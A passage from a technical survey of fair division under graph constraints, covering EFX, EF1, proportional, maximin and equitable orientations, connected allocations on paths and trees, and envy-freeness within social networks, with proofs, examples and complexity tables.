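Suppose the first literal is x and c₁ is the root of the clause's path. Then c₁ envies c₂, so c₂ can't take the worthless good that c₂ shares with x. That good must go to x, which is possible only if nobody envies x. So x must be the root of her own pair, which means the variable is true. The other two links work in the same way, so an EFX orientation exists exactly when some assignment gives every clause a true literal.

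This kind of hardness requires the path of five agents. Blažej and colleagues give a linear-time algorithm for the case where every good is worth 0 or 1, its two agents agree on the value, and no tree of goods worth 1 contains such a path.

### How close to bipartite?

Blažej and colleagues measured how far a graph is from bipartite by its min-uncut number, the fewest edges we must remove to make it bipartite. In every row of the table below except the first, the two agents who share a good value it equally.

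| Min-uncut number | Values | Does an EFX orientation always exist? | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | Yes | Polynomial time |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | Yes | Linear time |
| 1 | 0 and 1, except for one good | No | NP-hard |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | No | NP-hard |

The four-agent example belongs in the last row because we must remove two edges to make the complete graph on four vertices bipartite. If we delete the good shared by agents 1 and 4, the min-uncut number falls to 1 and an EFX orientation exists. Agent 1 takes the good worth 1 that she shares with agent 2, agent 4 takes the one she shares with agent 3, and the worthless goods go to agents 2 and 3.

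Changing one value breaks this solution. Suppose that the good shared by agents 2 and 3 is worth 0.5 to both, and that agent 2 gets it. (The case in which agent 3 gets it is symmetric.)

1. Agent 2 can't also have the good she shares with agent 1, because agent 1 would still envy her after losing the 0.5 good. So agent 1 gets it.
2. Agent 2 now envies agent 1, so agent 1 can hold nothing else. The worthless good that agents 1 and 3 share goes to agent 3.
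3. Agent 3 already holds a good, so she can't also take the one worth 1 that she shares with agent 4. Agent 4 gets it.
4. Agent 3 has nothing she values and envies both agents 2 and 4, so neither can hold a second good. But they share a worthless good, and one of them has to take it.

In the hardness proofs for nearly bipartite graphs, one pair of agents can constrain many others. Suppose that two agents share a good worth 1 and each also shares a worthless good with every agent in some set. Whichever of the two gets the valuable good can't hold anything else, so every agent in the set must get the worthless good it shares with her. Under EFX, no one may then envy the agents in the set, since removing a worthless good would change nothing. Blažej and colleagues attach two such pairs to a bipartite graph. The two valuable goods are the only edges that keep the whole graph from being bipartite.

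### Exact envy-freeness

*EF(X) Orientations* (Kanellopoulos, Nemery and colleagues, 2025) uses a pair like this to reduce finding an EF orientation to finding an EFX one. The reduction adds two agents who share a good worth 1 and each share a worthless good with every original agent. Every original agent then holds a worthless good, so for them EFX is the same as EF.

The reduction doesn't work in the other direction, and EF can be the easier of the two criteria. When all values are 0 or 1, Kanellopoulos and colleagues can decide in linear time whether an EF orientation exists, whereas the same question for EFX is NP-complete. Goods that nobody values make EFX difficult but have no effect on EF, so we can ignore them. On a simple graph, an EF orientation exists if and only if every group of two or more agents connected by goods that both their agents value meets one of two conditions:

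- the goods in the group form a cycle, or
- some member also values a good that the other agent who shares it does not.

Otherwise, the group has fewer goods than members, and someone gets nothing. On a multigraph, it is also enough if two agents in the group share an even number of goods that both value, because they can split these equally.

Deciding whether an EF orientation exists is NP-complete even on simple graphs where values can be 1 or 2 and every agent shares goods with exactly three others. On multigraphs, the problem is NP-complete even for two agents, since dividing their goods without envy can be as hard as PARTITION. Adding the extra pair of agents shows that deciding whether an EFX orientation exists is NP-complete for four agents on a multigraph. Earlier proofs needed eight or ten agents.

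### EFX orientations on multigraphs

When two agents can share several goods, even a path of four agents may have no EFX orientation. Suppose agents 1 and 2 share four goods worth 1 each, agents 3 and 4 share another four worth 1 each, and agents 2 and 3 share a single good worth 2.5. Each good has the same value for both agents who share it. By symmetry, we can assume agent 2 gets the good worth 2.5. Agent 3 can have at most two of the goods she shares with agent 4, because if she had three, agent 4 would have at most one and would still envy her after one was removed. So agent 3's goods are worth at most 2 to her, and she envies agent 2, who can therefore hold nothing else. Agent 1 then gets all four goods she shares with agent 2. Even after one of them is removed, agent 2 values the other three at 3, more than her own 2.5, which violates EFX.

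The problem disappears if agent 4 takes one of the four goods that agents 1 and 2 share, even though it is worth nothing to her. Agent 1's other three goods are then worth only 2 to agent 2 after one is removed. If agents 3 and 4 split their own goods equally, the allocation is EFX.

The 2026 work on bipartite multigraphs showed that the existence of an EFX orientation depends on the graph's diameter, which is the greatest number of steps between any two agents, and on how many goods two agents can share. If the graph has no cycles apart from parallel edges, an EFX orientation always exists when the diameter is at most 2, and also when the diameter is at most 4 and no two agents share more than two goods. Beyond these limits, some instances have no EFX orientation. With additive valuations, though, every bipartite multigraph has an orientation in which at least half the agents meet the EFX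 condition and the others meet it to within a factor of ½.

### EF1 for goods and chores

On a multigraph, not every orientation is EF1, and envy-cycle elimination can fail to produce an orientation because the agent whom nobody envies may not value any of the remaining goods, and swaps can give agents goods they don't value. In *EF1 and EFX Orientations*, Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues changed the algorithm in two ways. It gives the next good to one of the two agents who value it, choosing one whom the other doesn't envy. After each swap, agents return any goods they don't value, and the algorithm allocates these again later.

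The allocation stays EF1, because any agent who already envied the recipient doesn't care about the new good. Every swap makes the agents involved better off and no step makes anyone worse off, so there can be only finitely many swaps and the algorithm terminates. An EF1 orientation therefore always exists for monotone valuations, even if each good matters to an arbitrary set of agents instead of just two. The running time is proportional to the number of different values a bundle can have for an agent. This is pseudo-polynomial in general, but polynomial if each agent sorts her goods into a fixed number of types and cares only about how many she gets of each type.

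For chores, an EF1 orientation may not exist even on a simple graph. *Fair Orientations* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) first shows that no agent in an EF1 orientation can have two chores that are each disliked by both of its agents. Suppose agent i had two such chores, one shared with agent j and the other with someone else. Agent j's bundle would contain nothing that concerns i, so i would value it at 0. Her own bundle would still have a negative value after one chore was removed, so she would still envy j.

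It follows that an EF1 orientation exists exactly when every group of agents connected by such chores has at least as many agents as chores. Each agent can then take at most one of these chores, and the remaining chores go to agents who don't mind them. Sun and colleagues state this condition for the whole graph, but it has to hold in each connected group separately. For example, if four agents dislike all six of the chores they share with each other, adding agents elsewhere in the graph doesn't help them.

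Counting chores in each group takes polynomial time. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Fair Orientations of Chores* (2025) also gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an EFX orientation of chores on a simple graph if one exists. For goods, deciding whether an EFX orientation exists is NP-complete.

On multigraphs, both problems are NP-complete for chores. Sun and colleagues prove this for EF1 with three agents, by a reduction that starts from integers summing to 2T. For each integer, agents 1 and 2 share one small chore whose cost is that integer. Agent 3 shares two large chores with agent 1 and two with agent 2, each with a cost of 2T + 1. If one agent did both of the large chores she shares with another, the other agent's bundle would have zero cost to her, and she would still be envious after dropping one chore. So agents 1 and 2 each do exactly one large chore. When they compare bundles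 with each other, each drops her large chore, so neither may do more than half of the small chores, measured by cost. An EF1 orientation therefore exists exactly when the integers can be split into two sets with equal sums.

These definitions assume that an agent values chores that don't concern her at 0, so she sees no burden in them when someone else does them. Sun and colleagues consider this questionable. They argue that proportionality and equitability suit orientations better, because neither depends on how agents value items that don't concern them.

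### Proportional shares

The usual proportional share of 1/n can seem too low when only two agents can receive an item, because each of them may reasonably expect half of it. Sun and colleagues therefore define an agent's proportional share by dividing her value for each item relevant to her by the number of agents to whom it is relevant, then adding up the results. On a graph, this is half her total value for the items relevant to her.

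With this higher share, EF1 no longer implies PROP1. Suppose one agent shares a good worth 1 with each of ten others, and each of the others gets the good they share with her. This orientation is EF1, because each of them has only one good. But the first agent's share is 5, and adding one good to her empty bundle gives her only 1.

Deciding whether a PROP orientation exists is NP-complete even if all values are 1 or 2. The proof starts from a version of 3-SAT in which each variable appears twice as x and twice as not-x, and it makes each literal and each clause an agent. Agents x and not-x share a good worth 2, and each of them also shares a good worth 1 with each of the two clauses that contain her literal. Her total is 4, so her proportional share is 2. The agent who gets the good worth 2 is the true literal and can leave her two smaller goods to the clauses, while the false literal must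 keep both of hers. Each clause also has a proportional share of 2. She can get 1 from a separate group of dummy agents, so she needs one more good, which must come from a true literal. With values of 0 and 1, the problem reduces to matching agents with goods and takes polynomial time.

PROPX strengthens PROP1 by requiring an agent to reach her share whichever missing good she adds. For chores without graph constraints, PROPX allocations always exist. A PROPX orientation may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-complete for both goods and chores, even on simple graphs with binary valuations. The first four-agent example has no PROPX orientation. Everyone's share there is ½, so an agent who misses out on a good worth 1 must hold all of her worthless goods. One agent from each pair is in this position, and both would have to hold the same worthless good, which is impossible.

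A PROP1 orientation, by contrast, always exists and can also be fPO. Sun and colleagues find one in polynomial time, whether the items are goods, chores or a mixture, and no matter how many agents each item matters to.

1. **Split.** Divide each item equally among the agents to whom it is relevant, so that everyone has exactly her share.
2. **Improve.** Find an fPO division, still with split items, that makes nobody worse off and in which the links between agents and the items they hold parts of contain no cycle.
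3. **Round.** Give each split item to one of the agents who hold part of it.

For goods on a graph, split goods that form no cycles connect the agents in trees. The allocation can be rounded by choosing a root in each tree and giving each split good to whichever of its two agents is closer to the root. Each agent then loses at most her part of one good, so adding that good would bring her back to her share. The result is still fPO because each good goes to an agent who already held some of it. On a simple graph it is also EF1, as is every allocation that gives each good to one of its two agents.

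### Maximin shares

On a simple graph, everyone's maximin share is 0, because an agent values at most n − 1 goods, too few to put one in each of n bundles. On multigraphs, maximin shares can be positive. *Exact and approximate maximin share allocations in multi-graphs* (Christodoulou and Mastrakoulis, 2025) proves that when valuations are additive, some allocation always gives everyone her full share, which is not guaranteed for additive valuations in general.

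In one method, agents take turns. The first agent takes her favorite good. The other agent to whom that good matters goes next and takes her favorite remaining good, and so on. If no remaining good matters to the next agent, anyone can continue.

An agent who loses a good therefore chooses immediately afterward, and she values her choice at least as much as the next good she loses. So her bundle is worth at least as much to her as all the goods she lost except the first. If V is the total value to her of all the goods and f is her value for the first good she lost, she gets at least (V − f)/2. Sun and colleagues call this kind of guarantee strong PROP1 because adding f/2 to the value of her bundle is enough to reach V/2, whereas PROP1 allows adding the full value of a good.

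With three or more agents, this also gives her at least her maximin share μ. She can split the goods into three or more bundles worth at least μ each, and removing the good worth f affects only one of them. The others are together worth at least 2μ, so (V − f)/2 is at least μ. The method takes polynomial time and doesn't need to compute anyone's maximin share.

Some guarantees remain with more general valuations. Christodoulou and Mastrakoulis showed that with three or more agents, every agent can always get at least 2/3 of their maximin share if each agent's value for a bundle is the highest of several additive valuations. For subadditive valuations, they proved that the best possible guarantee is 1/2 of the maximin share.

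### Equitability

The greedy rule that guarantees EQ1 without a graph doesn't carry over to orientations, because the agent who has fallen behind may not value any of the remaining goods. Suppose that each pair among four agents shares a good worth ⅓ to both, and two other agents share a single good worth 1 to both. One of those two gets nothing. The first four agents divide six goods, so one of them gets at least two and still has ⅓ after losing one. No orientation is therefore EQ1, even though each agent values all the goods at 1 in total. Every orientation is still EF1, because the graph is simple.

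Deciding whether an EQ1 orientation exists is NP-complete. Sun and colleagues prove hardness by a reduction from PARTITION, where the input is a list of integers x₁, …, xₖ that sum to S.

| Agents who share a good | Value to the first | Value to the second |
|---|---|---|
| w and z; x and y | ¾ | ¾ |
| w and x; x and z; z and y; y and w | ⅛ | ⅛ |
| i and i′, for each integer xᵢ | ¾ | 1 |
| p and p′; q and q′ | ¾ | 1 |
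| p and i; q and i, for each integer xᵢ | xᵢ/(4S) | ⅛ |

The agents w, x, y and z ensure that everyone gets at least ⅛. One of w and z gets a good worth ¾, and so does one of x and y. Those two agents both value another good at ⅛, and one of them has to take it. That agent still has at least ⅛ after losing any one good, so EQ1 requires everyone else to have at least ⅛ too.

Agents i′, p′ and q′ each value only one good, so each must get that good. Agent i therefore has to reach ⅛ with a good that p or q also values. This leaves at most one of those two goods for p and q, who together get at most the sum of all xᵢ/(4S), which is ¼. Each needs ⅛, so each must get exactly that. The integers whose goods go to p then have the same sum as those whose goods go to q.

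Conversely, if such a split exists, we give p and q their goods accordingly and give each agent i her other good. Among the first four agents, w takes the goods she shares with x and z, x takes the one she shares with y, z takes the one she shares with x, and y takes the remaining two. Everyone then has at least ⅛, and nobody has more than ⅛ after losing her best good, so the orientation is EQ1.

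Similar reductions show that deciding whether an EQ or EQX orientation exists is NP-complete. All three results also hold for chores and for normalized valuations. It is unknown whether pseudo-polynomial algorithms exist for these problems. On a simple graph of goods, deciding whether an orientation that is both EF1 and EQ1 exists is as hard as deciding whether an EQ1 orientation exists, because every orientation is EF1.

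The table lists what is known about orientations for each criterion. "NP-complete" refers to deciding whether one exists.

| Criterion | Goods | Chores |
|---|---|---|
| EF | May not exist; NP-complete, but linear time for values 0 and 1 | May not exist; NP-complete on multigraphs |
| EFX | May not exist; NP-complete even for values 0 and 1; always exists on bipartite simple graphs | May not exist; polynomial time on simple graphs, NP-complete on multigraphs |
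| EF1 | Always exists; pseudo-polynomial time | May not exist; polynomial time on simple graphs, NP-complete on multigraphs |
| PROP | May not exist; NP-complete, but polynomial time for values 0 and 1 | May not exist; NP-complete, but polynomial time for values 0 and −1 |
| PROPX | May not exist; NP-complete even for values 0 and 1 | May not exist; NP-complete even for values 0 and −1 |
| PROP1 and fPO | Always exists; polynomial time | Always exists; polynomial time |
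| Strong PROP1 and MMS, three or more agents | Always exists; polynomial time | Not settled by these results |
| EQ, EQ1 or EQX | May not exist; NP-complete | May not exist; NP-complete |

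## What if each agent's items must be connected in a graph?

In connected fair division, the items are the vertices of a graph, and an edge joins two items that are next to each other. In an orientation, by contrast, each item is an edge between two agents. Each agent's bundle must be connected, so that one can get from any item in it to any other without leaving the bundle. *Fair Division of a Graph* (Bouveret, Cechlárová and colleagues, 2017) introduced the model with the example of a university department moving to a new building, where each research group wants adjacent offices. Other examples are plots of land and time slots, which form a path. If the graph is complete, every bundle is connected, so the constraint has no effect.

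When bundles must be connected, the maximin share is defined using only splits into connected bundles, so it can be lower than the standard one. An allocation is Pareto optimal (PO) if no other connected allocation improves on it. The items are goods unless stated otherwise.

### Proportionality, envy and maximin shares

Deciding whether a proportional (PROP) allocation exists is NP-complete even on a path, and even if the values are small numbers. Bouveret and colleagues reduce from the problem of deciding whether s of r given three-element sets can cover 3s elements exactly once. The path has three consecutive items for each set, one per element, and s large items. Each element has an agent who accepts any item that stands for it. Each set has an agent who accepts either one large item or all three of the set's items. Only s set agents can get large items, so the other r − s must take whole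 triples. This leaves s triples for the element agents, who can all get an item they accept only if those s sets form an exact cover.

On a star, where one central item is adjacent to all others, the problem takes polynomial time. Only the agent with the center can have more than one item, so an algorithm can try giving the center to each agent in turn and match the others to single items they accept. Envy-freeness (EF) is harder because it also depends on which other items the agent with the center gets. Deciding whether an EF allocation of all the items exists is NP-complete on both paths and stars.

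Bouveret and colleagues proved that if the graph is a tree (a connected graph with no cycles), there is always an allocation that gives every agent her maximin share (MMS). Without a graph, some instances have no such allocation. When the graph is a path, the proof resembles a moving-knife procedure.

1. Go through the items from left to right, adding each to a bundle.
2. As soon as the bundle is worth an agent's maximin share to her, give it to her.
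3. Repeat with the remaining items and agents. The last agent gets everything left over.

Any agent still waiting when the first bundle goes to someone else can split the original path into n connected parts that are each worth at least her share. Without its last item, the first bundle was worth less than her share to her, so her first part must include that item. The bundle therefore lies within her first part, and the other n − 1 parts remain for the n − 1 remaining agents.

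On a tree, we choose a root and look for an item v such that no agent accepts any single branch below v, but some agent accepts v together with everything below it. That agent takes these items. In any other agent's split, the part containing v must also contain everything below v, since a part entirely below v would be worth too little. So she again loses at most one part. The same procedure also computes the shares in polynomial time, whereas computing standard maximin shares is NP-hard.

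A single cycle is enough to break this guarantee. Bouveret and colleagues give an example with eight items in a ring and four agents:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Agents 3 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Each agent's share is 5. Agents 1 and 2 reach it by cutting the ring into ab, cd, ef and gh, and agents 3 and 4 by cutting it into bc, de, fg and ha. No single item is worth 5, so each agent must get exactly two, and these are the only two ways to cut the ring into pairs. Neither gives everyone their share, because agents 3 and 4 both accept only ab from the first, and agents 1 and 2 both accept only bc from the second.

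### The price of connectivity

An agent's connected maximin share may be much smaller than her standard one. In *The Price of Connectivity in Fair Division*, Bei, Igarashi and colleagues (2019) studied the lowest possible ratio of the connected share to the standard share on a given graph. For two agents, some connected allocation always gives both their connected shares, so this ratio is also the largest fraction of the standard share that connected allocations can guarantee to both.

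| Graph | Ratio for two agents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Path with at least three items | 1/2 | Values 1, 2, 1 along the path give shares of 1 and 2 |
| Removing one item leaves k ≥ 2 separate parts, and never more | 1/k | That item is worth k, and one item in each part is worth 1 |
| Removing two items can disconnect the graph, but removing one can't | 3/4 | Values 2, 3, 2, 1 around a ring give shares of 3 and 4 |
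| Disconnecting the graph takes three or more removals | At least 3/4 | Some graphs that need five removals still have a ratio of exactly 3/4 |

For n agents on a path with at least 2n − 1 items, the ratio is 1/n. With three agents and items worth 1, 3, 1, 3, 1 in path order, the standard share is 3, because the three items worth 1 can form one bundle. But any split into three connected bundles leaves one worth at most 1.

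Connectivity is a greater obstacle to envy-freeness up to any good (EFX). Two agents always have an EFX allocation when there is no graph, but Bei and colleagues showed that only complete graphs guarantee one in which each agent's items are connected. On a star with m ≥ 3 items, ending the envy between two agents may require removing m − 2 goods.

### EF1 and outer items

When bundles must be connected, EF1 can be defined in two ways. The ordinary definition allows the removal of any one item from the envied bundle. *Almost Envy-Free Allocations with Connected Bundles* (Bilò, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2018) uses a stricter definition, which we call outer EF1, where removing the item must leave the envied bundle connected. Suppose two agents both value four items on a path at 2, 1, 3 and 1. If one agent gets the first item and the other gets the rest, removing the item worth 3 ends the envy,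 so the allocation is EF1 in the ordinary sense. It isn't outer EF1, because that item is in the middle of its bundle and removing either end item leaves a bundle worth 4. Cutting the path in half gives an outer EF1 allocation.

On a path, two agents can always reach outer EF1 with a discrete version of cut-and-choose. Agent 1 names the first item j such that the items up to and including j are worth at least as much to her as those after it. Agent 2 chooses the items on one side of j, and agent 1 gets the other side together with j. Agent 2 doesn't envy agent 1 once j is removed. Agent 1 doesn't envy agent 2, because her choice of j ensures that either side together with j is worth at least as much to her as the other side.

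This method needs only an ordering of the items in which every initial segment and every final segment is connected. Bilò and colleagues proved that a connected graph guarantees EF1 for two agents if and only if it has such an ordering. A star with three leaves has no such ordering. If all four of its items are worth 1 to both agents, one agent gets at least three and the other at most one, which violates EF1.

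For more agents on a path, Bilò and colleagues borrowed methods from cake-cutting. A discrete version of Walter Stromquist's moving-knife procedure works for three agents, and a topological argument works for four. For five or more, they could guarantee only EF2. Igarashi (2022), in *How to cut a discrete cake fairly*, then proved that a connected EF1 allocation always exists for any number of agents with monotone valuations. *Connected EF1 Allocations Exist in Discrete Chore Cutting* (2026) proves the corresponding result for chores on a path.

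These results for goods extend to any graph with a Hamiltonian path, which is a path that visits every vertex once, since we can ignore the other edges. Bousquet, Connor and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Division of Graphs*, showed that such a path isn't necessary when all agents have the same monotone valuation. Their "double sun" starts with at least six items that are all adjacent to each other. Three separate pairs of these items each get two extra items, which are adjacent only to the two members of the pair. A path that visits every item can pass through only one of a pair's extra items, so the other must be an end of the path. Three pairs would require three ends, so the graph has no Hamiltonian path. It still has an outer EF1 allocation for any number of such agents.

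On trees, the guarantee can fail even with many agents. For identical binary valuations, Bousquet and colleagues determined the exact threshold number of agents at or above which an outer EF1 allocation always exists. On a star with ten leaves, the threshold is ten, and for every number of agents from two to nine, some instance has no such allocation. This is because outer EF1 doesn't allow removing the center from a bundle that also contains two or more leaves, since the remaining items would be disconnected. In general, the threshold approaches the number of items as the number of leaves grows. Deciding whether an outer EF1 allocation exists is NP-complete even for identical additive valuations on some simple graphs, such as variants of stars.

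### Envy and equality on a cake

Alon showed that a cake always has a division that is both exactly envy-free and exactly equitable, but the pieces may consist of many scattered parts. If each agent must get a single interval, equitability (EQ) is always compatible with proportionality but not always with envy-freeness. Misra, Sonar and colleagues (2021), in *Equitable Division of a Path*, credit the proportionality result to Katarína Cechlárová and co-authors and the envy-freeness result to Steven Brams and co-authors.

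EQ and PROP are compatible. A moving knife always finds a connected proportional division, and we can always shift its cuts, keeping the agents in the same left-to-right order, until all n agents have the same value. Suppose this common value were below 1/n. The first agent would then have less than before, so the first cut must have moved left. The second agent's piece would start further left and still be worth less than before, so the second cut must have moved left too, and so on. But then the last agent's piece would contain all of her old one and be worth at least 1/n, which is a contradiction.

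Envy-freeness is harder to satisfy. For each order of the agents, requiring them to value their own pieces equally usually determines every cut, so three agents have only six possible divisions. Suppose agents 1 and 2 value every part of the cake by its length, while agent 3 values only the first and last thirds, at ½ each, spread evenly within each third.

- If agent 3 is in the middle, the pieces have lengths ¼, ½ and ¼, and each agent values her own at ¼. Agents 1 and 2 envy agent 3, whose piece is worth ½ to them.
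- If agent 3 is at one end, her piece has length ¼, the others have length ⅜, and each agent values her own at ⅜. The piece at the other end contains a whole third that agent 3 values at ½, so she envies its owner.

The second division is proportional, but no connected division of this cake is both EQ and EF.

### EF1 and EQ1 on a path

With two agents, the conflict disappears, including in the discrete version. Suppose two agents divide items on a path, with valuations normalized so that each values all the items together at T. Let j be the first item for which the two agents' values for the items up to and including j add up to at least T. Each agent has a value for the items to the left of j and a value for those to the right. The agent with the highest of these four values gets the corresponding side, and the other agent gets j and the other side.

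Suppose the highest number is agent 1's value for the left side. The right side is worth no more than this to either agent, so removing j from agent 2's bundle eliminates any envy agent 1 has and any inequality in agent 2's favor. The two agents' values for the left side add up to less than T, so agent 2 values her own bundle at more than agent 1 values the left side. Agent 2 values the left side no more than agent 1 does, so she doesn't envy agent 1 either. The same argument works for the other three cases. The allocation is EF1 and EQ1, even if only outer items can be removed. With three or more agents, EF1 and EQ1 can conflict even without a graph.

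EQ1 alone can always be achieved on a path, for any number of agents with monotone valuations and any left-to-right order of the agents. Misra and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds such an allocation.

1. **Find the best minimum.** Find the largest value θ such that everyone can have at least θ in the given order. To test a value, go from left to right and give each agent just enough items to reach it. Let θ′ be the next higher value that any connected bundle has for any agent.
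2. **Work from the left.** Give each agent just enough items to reach θ′, as long as all the agents after her can still reach θ. Stop at the first agent for whom this is impossible.
3. **Work from the right.** Starting with the last agent, give each agent just enough items to reach θ. The agent at whom step 2 stopped gets everything left in the middle.

The agent in the middle has a value of exactly θ, since otherwise step 2 would not have stopped at her. Every other agent has at least θ, and at most θ without the last item she received. The allocation is therefore EQ1. It also gives the worst-off agent as much as any connected allocation in that order can.

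Choosing the order is the difficult part. *Fair, Efficient and Connected Allocations on Graphs* (Bandopadhyay, Datta and colleagues, 2026) points out that maximizing the lowest value over all orders is NP-hard on a path, because deciding whether a PROP allocation exists is a special case. Maximizing the total value is also NP-hard on a path, although without a graph it only requires giving each item to an agent who values it most.

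### Six items on a path

Pareto optimality is harder to reconcile with equality. Two agents divide six items on a path:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

If bundles don't have to be connected in the path, we can give a and f to agent 1 and the other four items to agent 2. Agent 1's value is 6 and agent 2's is 4. Removing one item from agent 1's bundle lowers her value to 3, so the allocation is EQ1. It is also envy-free, and it is PO because agent 1 has the only items she values and agent 2 values all items equally.

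Agent 1 can't have both a and f in a connected bundle unless she gets all six items. Only 12 of the 64 allocations are connected. By symmetry, it doesn't matter which end agent 1's items come from, so the table covers all 12.

| Items agent 1 gets from one end | Agent 1's value | Agent 2's value | EQ1 | PO among connected allocations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | No | Yes |
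| 2 | 3 | 4 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | No | Yes |

No connected allocation is both EQ1 and PO, but other pairs of criteria can be satisfied together. The allocation that gives agent 1 one item is EF and PO, and the one that gives her three items is exactly EF and EQ.

If two agents value every item positively, a connected leximin allocation on a path is always EQ1 and PO. The argument is the same as without a graph, except that the item moved between the agents must be the one next to the cut. The guarantee can fail when some values are zero.

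### Pareto optimality with fairness on a path

Igarashi and Peters (2018), in *Pareto-Optimal Allocation of Indivisible Goods with Connectivity Constraints*, found that EF1 and PO can also conflict on a path. In their example, agents 1, 2 and 3 each want items 1 to 4 and 7 to 10, and agent 4 wants only items 5 and 6. All values are 0 or 1. If each agent's items didn't have to be connected, agent 4 would get items 5 and 6, and the others would split the remaining eight items as 3, 3 and 2.

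On the path, none of the first three agents can hold both 5 and 6, because agent 4 would then have nothing she wants and would still envy the owner after one item was removed. So each of the three has a bundle within items 1 to 5 or within items 6 to 10. If all three were on the same side, one of them would have at most one item she wants, and giving her the four wanted items on the other side would be a Pareto improvement. So two are on one side and one is on the other. By PO, the agent alone on her side gets all four wanted items there. The other two share the four wanted items on their side, so one of them has at most two and envies the agent with four even after one is removed.

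Finding a PO allocation on a path is easy. We take an agent who values the first item, give her the shortest stretch from there that contains everything she values, and repeat with the remaining agents and items. (Items at the start that nobody values can go to anyone later.) The result may be very unfair, since the first agent gets everything she values. On trees, finding any PO allocation is NP-hard, even with binary valuations. Igarashi and Peters build instances in which all agents can get their best possible bundles at once if and only if an exact cover exists. When a cover exists, every PO allocation must give all agents their best bundles, so an algorithm that finds a PO allocation would reveal whether there is a cover.

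Since Pareto improvements never lower anyone's value, an allocation that is both MMS and PO always exists on a tree. But finding one is NP-hard even on a path, where each criterion is easy to meet alone. The proof separates the parts of an instance like the one above with stretches of extra items, each valued by its own agent, who values nothing else. MMS guarantees her an item there, so no other agent's bundle can extend from one part of the path to the next, and the problem remains hard even on a path. If the valuations are binary and each agent wants one interval of the path, with no interval strictly inside another, a moving-knife algorithm finds an allocation that is both MMS and PO in polynomial time.

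For EF1 and PO, the hardness proof gives certain agents a private copy of an instance with no solution, such as the ten-item one. If such an agent takes her bundle from this copy, the allocation cannot be both EF1 and PO, so she must get a bundle from the main part of the path. All of these agents can do so only if an exact cover exists. Misra and colleagues strengthened this result and extended it to EQ1, using instances in which each agent wants at most six items and at most four agents want each item. Without a graph, deciding whether an EQ1 and PO allocation exists takes polynomial time for binary valuations.

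The following table summarizes the results for paths. The hardness results hold even for binary valuations, with no limit on the number of agents.

| Criteria on a path | Does a connected allocation always exist? | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| MMS | Yes | Polynomial time |
| EQ1 | Yes | Polynomial time |
| PO | Yes | Polynomial time |
| MMS and PO | Yes | NP-hard to find |
| EQ1 and PO | No | NP-hard to decide |
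| EF1 and PO | No | NP-hard to decide |
| EQ1 or EF1, with maximum total value | No | NP-hard to decide |

### Small numbers of agents

Connectedness can also make a problem easier. There are 2ᵐ ways to divide m items between two agents, but if the graph is a path, only 2m of them are connected. For any fixed number of agents, the number of connected allocations of a path is polynomial in m, so we can list them all and test any combination of the criteria above, including PO. Without a graph, deciding whether an EF and PO allocation exists is NP-hard even for two agents.

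This advantage depends on the graph. Bouveret and colleagues use the numbers in a PARTITION instance as items and add two worthless items, each adjacent to all the numbers. If two agents each take one of the worthless items, they can divide the numbers in any way. Deciding whether a PROP allocation exists is therefore NP-complete even for two agents with identical valuations.

Argyrios Deligkas, Eduard Eiben and co-authors studied which restrictions make PROP, EF, EF1 and EFX tractable. According to Bandopadhyay and colleagues, they found algorithms that run in polynomial time when the number of agents and the graph's clique-width, a measure of its complexity, are both fixed. The same is true when the number of different valuations and the graph's treewidth, which measures how far it is from being a tree, are both fixed. In both cases, the exponent of the input size in the running time grows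 with the fixed quantities. Avoiding this also requires limiting how large the values can be and restricting the graph further.

Leaving some items unallocated makes PROP easier but helps less with envy. Gahlawat and Zehavi (2023) studied the case where only p items have to be allocated in *Parameterized Complexity of Incomplete Connected Fair Division*. For PROP, they found a randomized algorithm whose running time is a polynomial in the input size multiplied by a factor that depends only on p. For EF, EF1 and EFX, they gave evidence that no such algorithm exists, even if the factor can also depend on the number of agents.

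Connectedness is not always the right requirement. Madathil (2023), in *Fair Division of a Graph into Compact Bundles*, notes that a connected set of offices may stretch along a narrow corridor, and instead requires every item in a bundle to be within a fixed distance of one of a few central items. With one center and no effective limit on distance, this is the same as connectedness, so Madathil's algorithm for few agents and graphs of small treewidth handles both requirements.

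## What if a graph records who sees whom, which items clash, or where tasks lie?

People often compare themselves only with colleagues or neighbors, and a graph can record who compares themselves with whom. In other problems, a graph shows which items can't go to the same agent or which places someone has to visit.

### Comparisons within a network

Bredereck, Kaczmarczyk and Niedermeier (2020), in *Envy-Free Allocations Respecting Social Networks*, use a directed graph with an arrow from each agent to everyone she compares herself with. An allocation is graph-envy-free if each agent values her own bundle at least as much as that of anyone she compares herself with. If every agent compares herself with every other, this is ordinary envy-freeness.

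For example, a company gives four rewards to a team leader and two sales managers. The managers want all four equally, while the leader wants only a new office and an award. No allocation of all four rewards is envy-free in the ordinary sense. If one manager gets two, the other needs two as well, which leaves the leader with nothing. If neither does, the leader gets at least two, and the managers envy her. But if the managers don't see what the leader gets, she can have the office and the award, each manager can have one of the other rewards, and nobody envies anyone they can see. This allocation is also PO, since every reward goes to someone who wants it.

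If the arrows form no cycle, as in a strict hierarchy, some agent is watched by nobody, and giving her everything is graph-envy-free. An allocation that is also PO can be found in linear time, whereas deciding whether an ordinary EF and PO allocation exists is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. The agents are ordered so that each comes before everyone she watches, and each in turn takes every remaining item she values. An agent doesn't envy anyone she watches, because those agents get only items worth nothing to her. The first agent has everything she values, and a Pareto improvement can't take any of it away. The second agent therefore can't gain either, and the same argument applies to each later agent. The allocation may still seem unfair, since the last agents may get nothing. Bredereck and colleagues suggest adding a condition that also considers items held by agents she doesn't watch.

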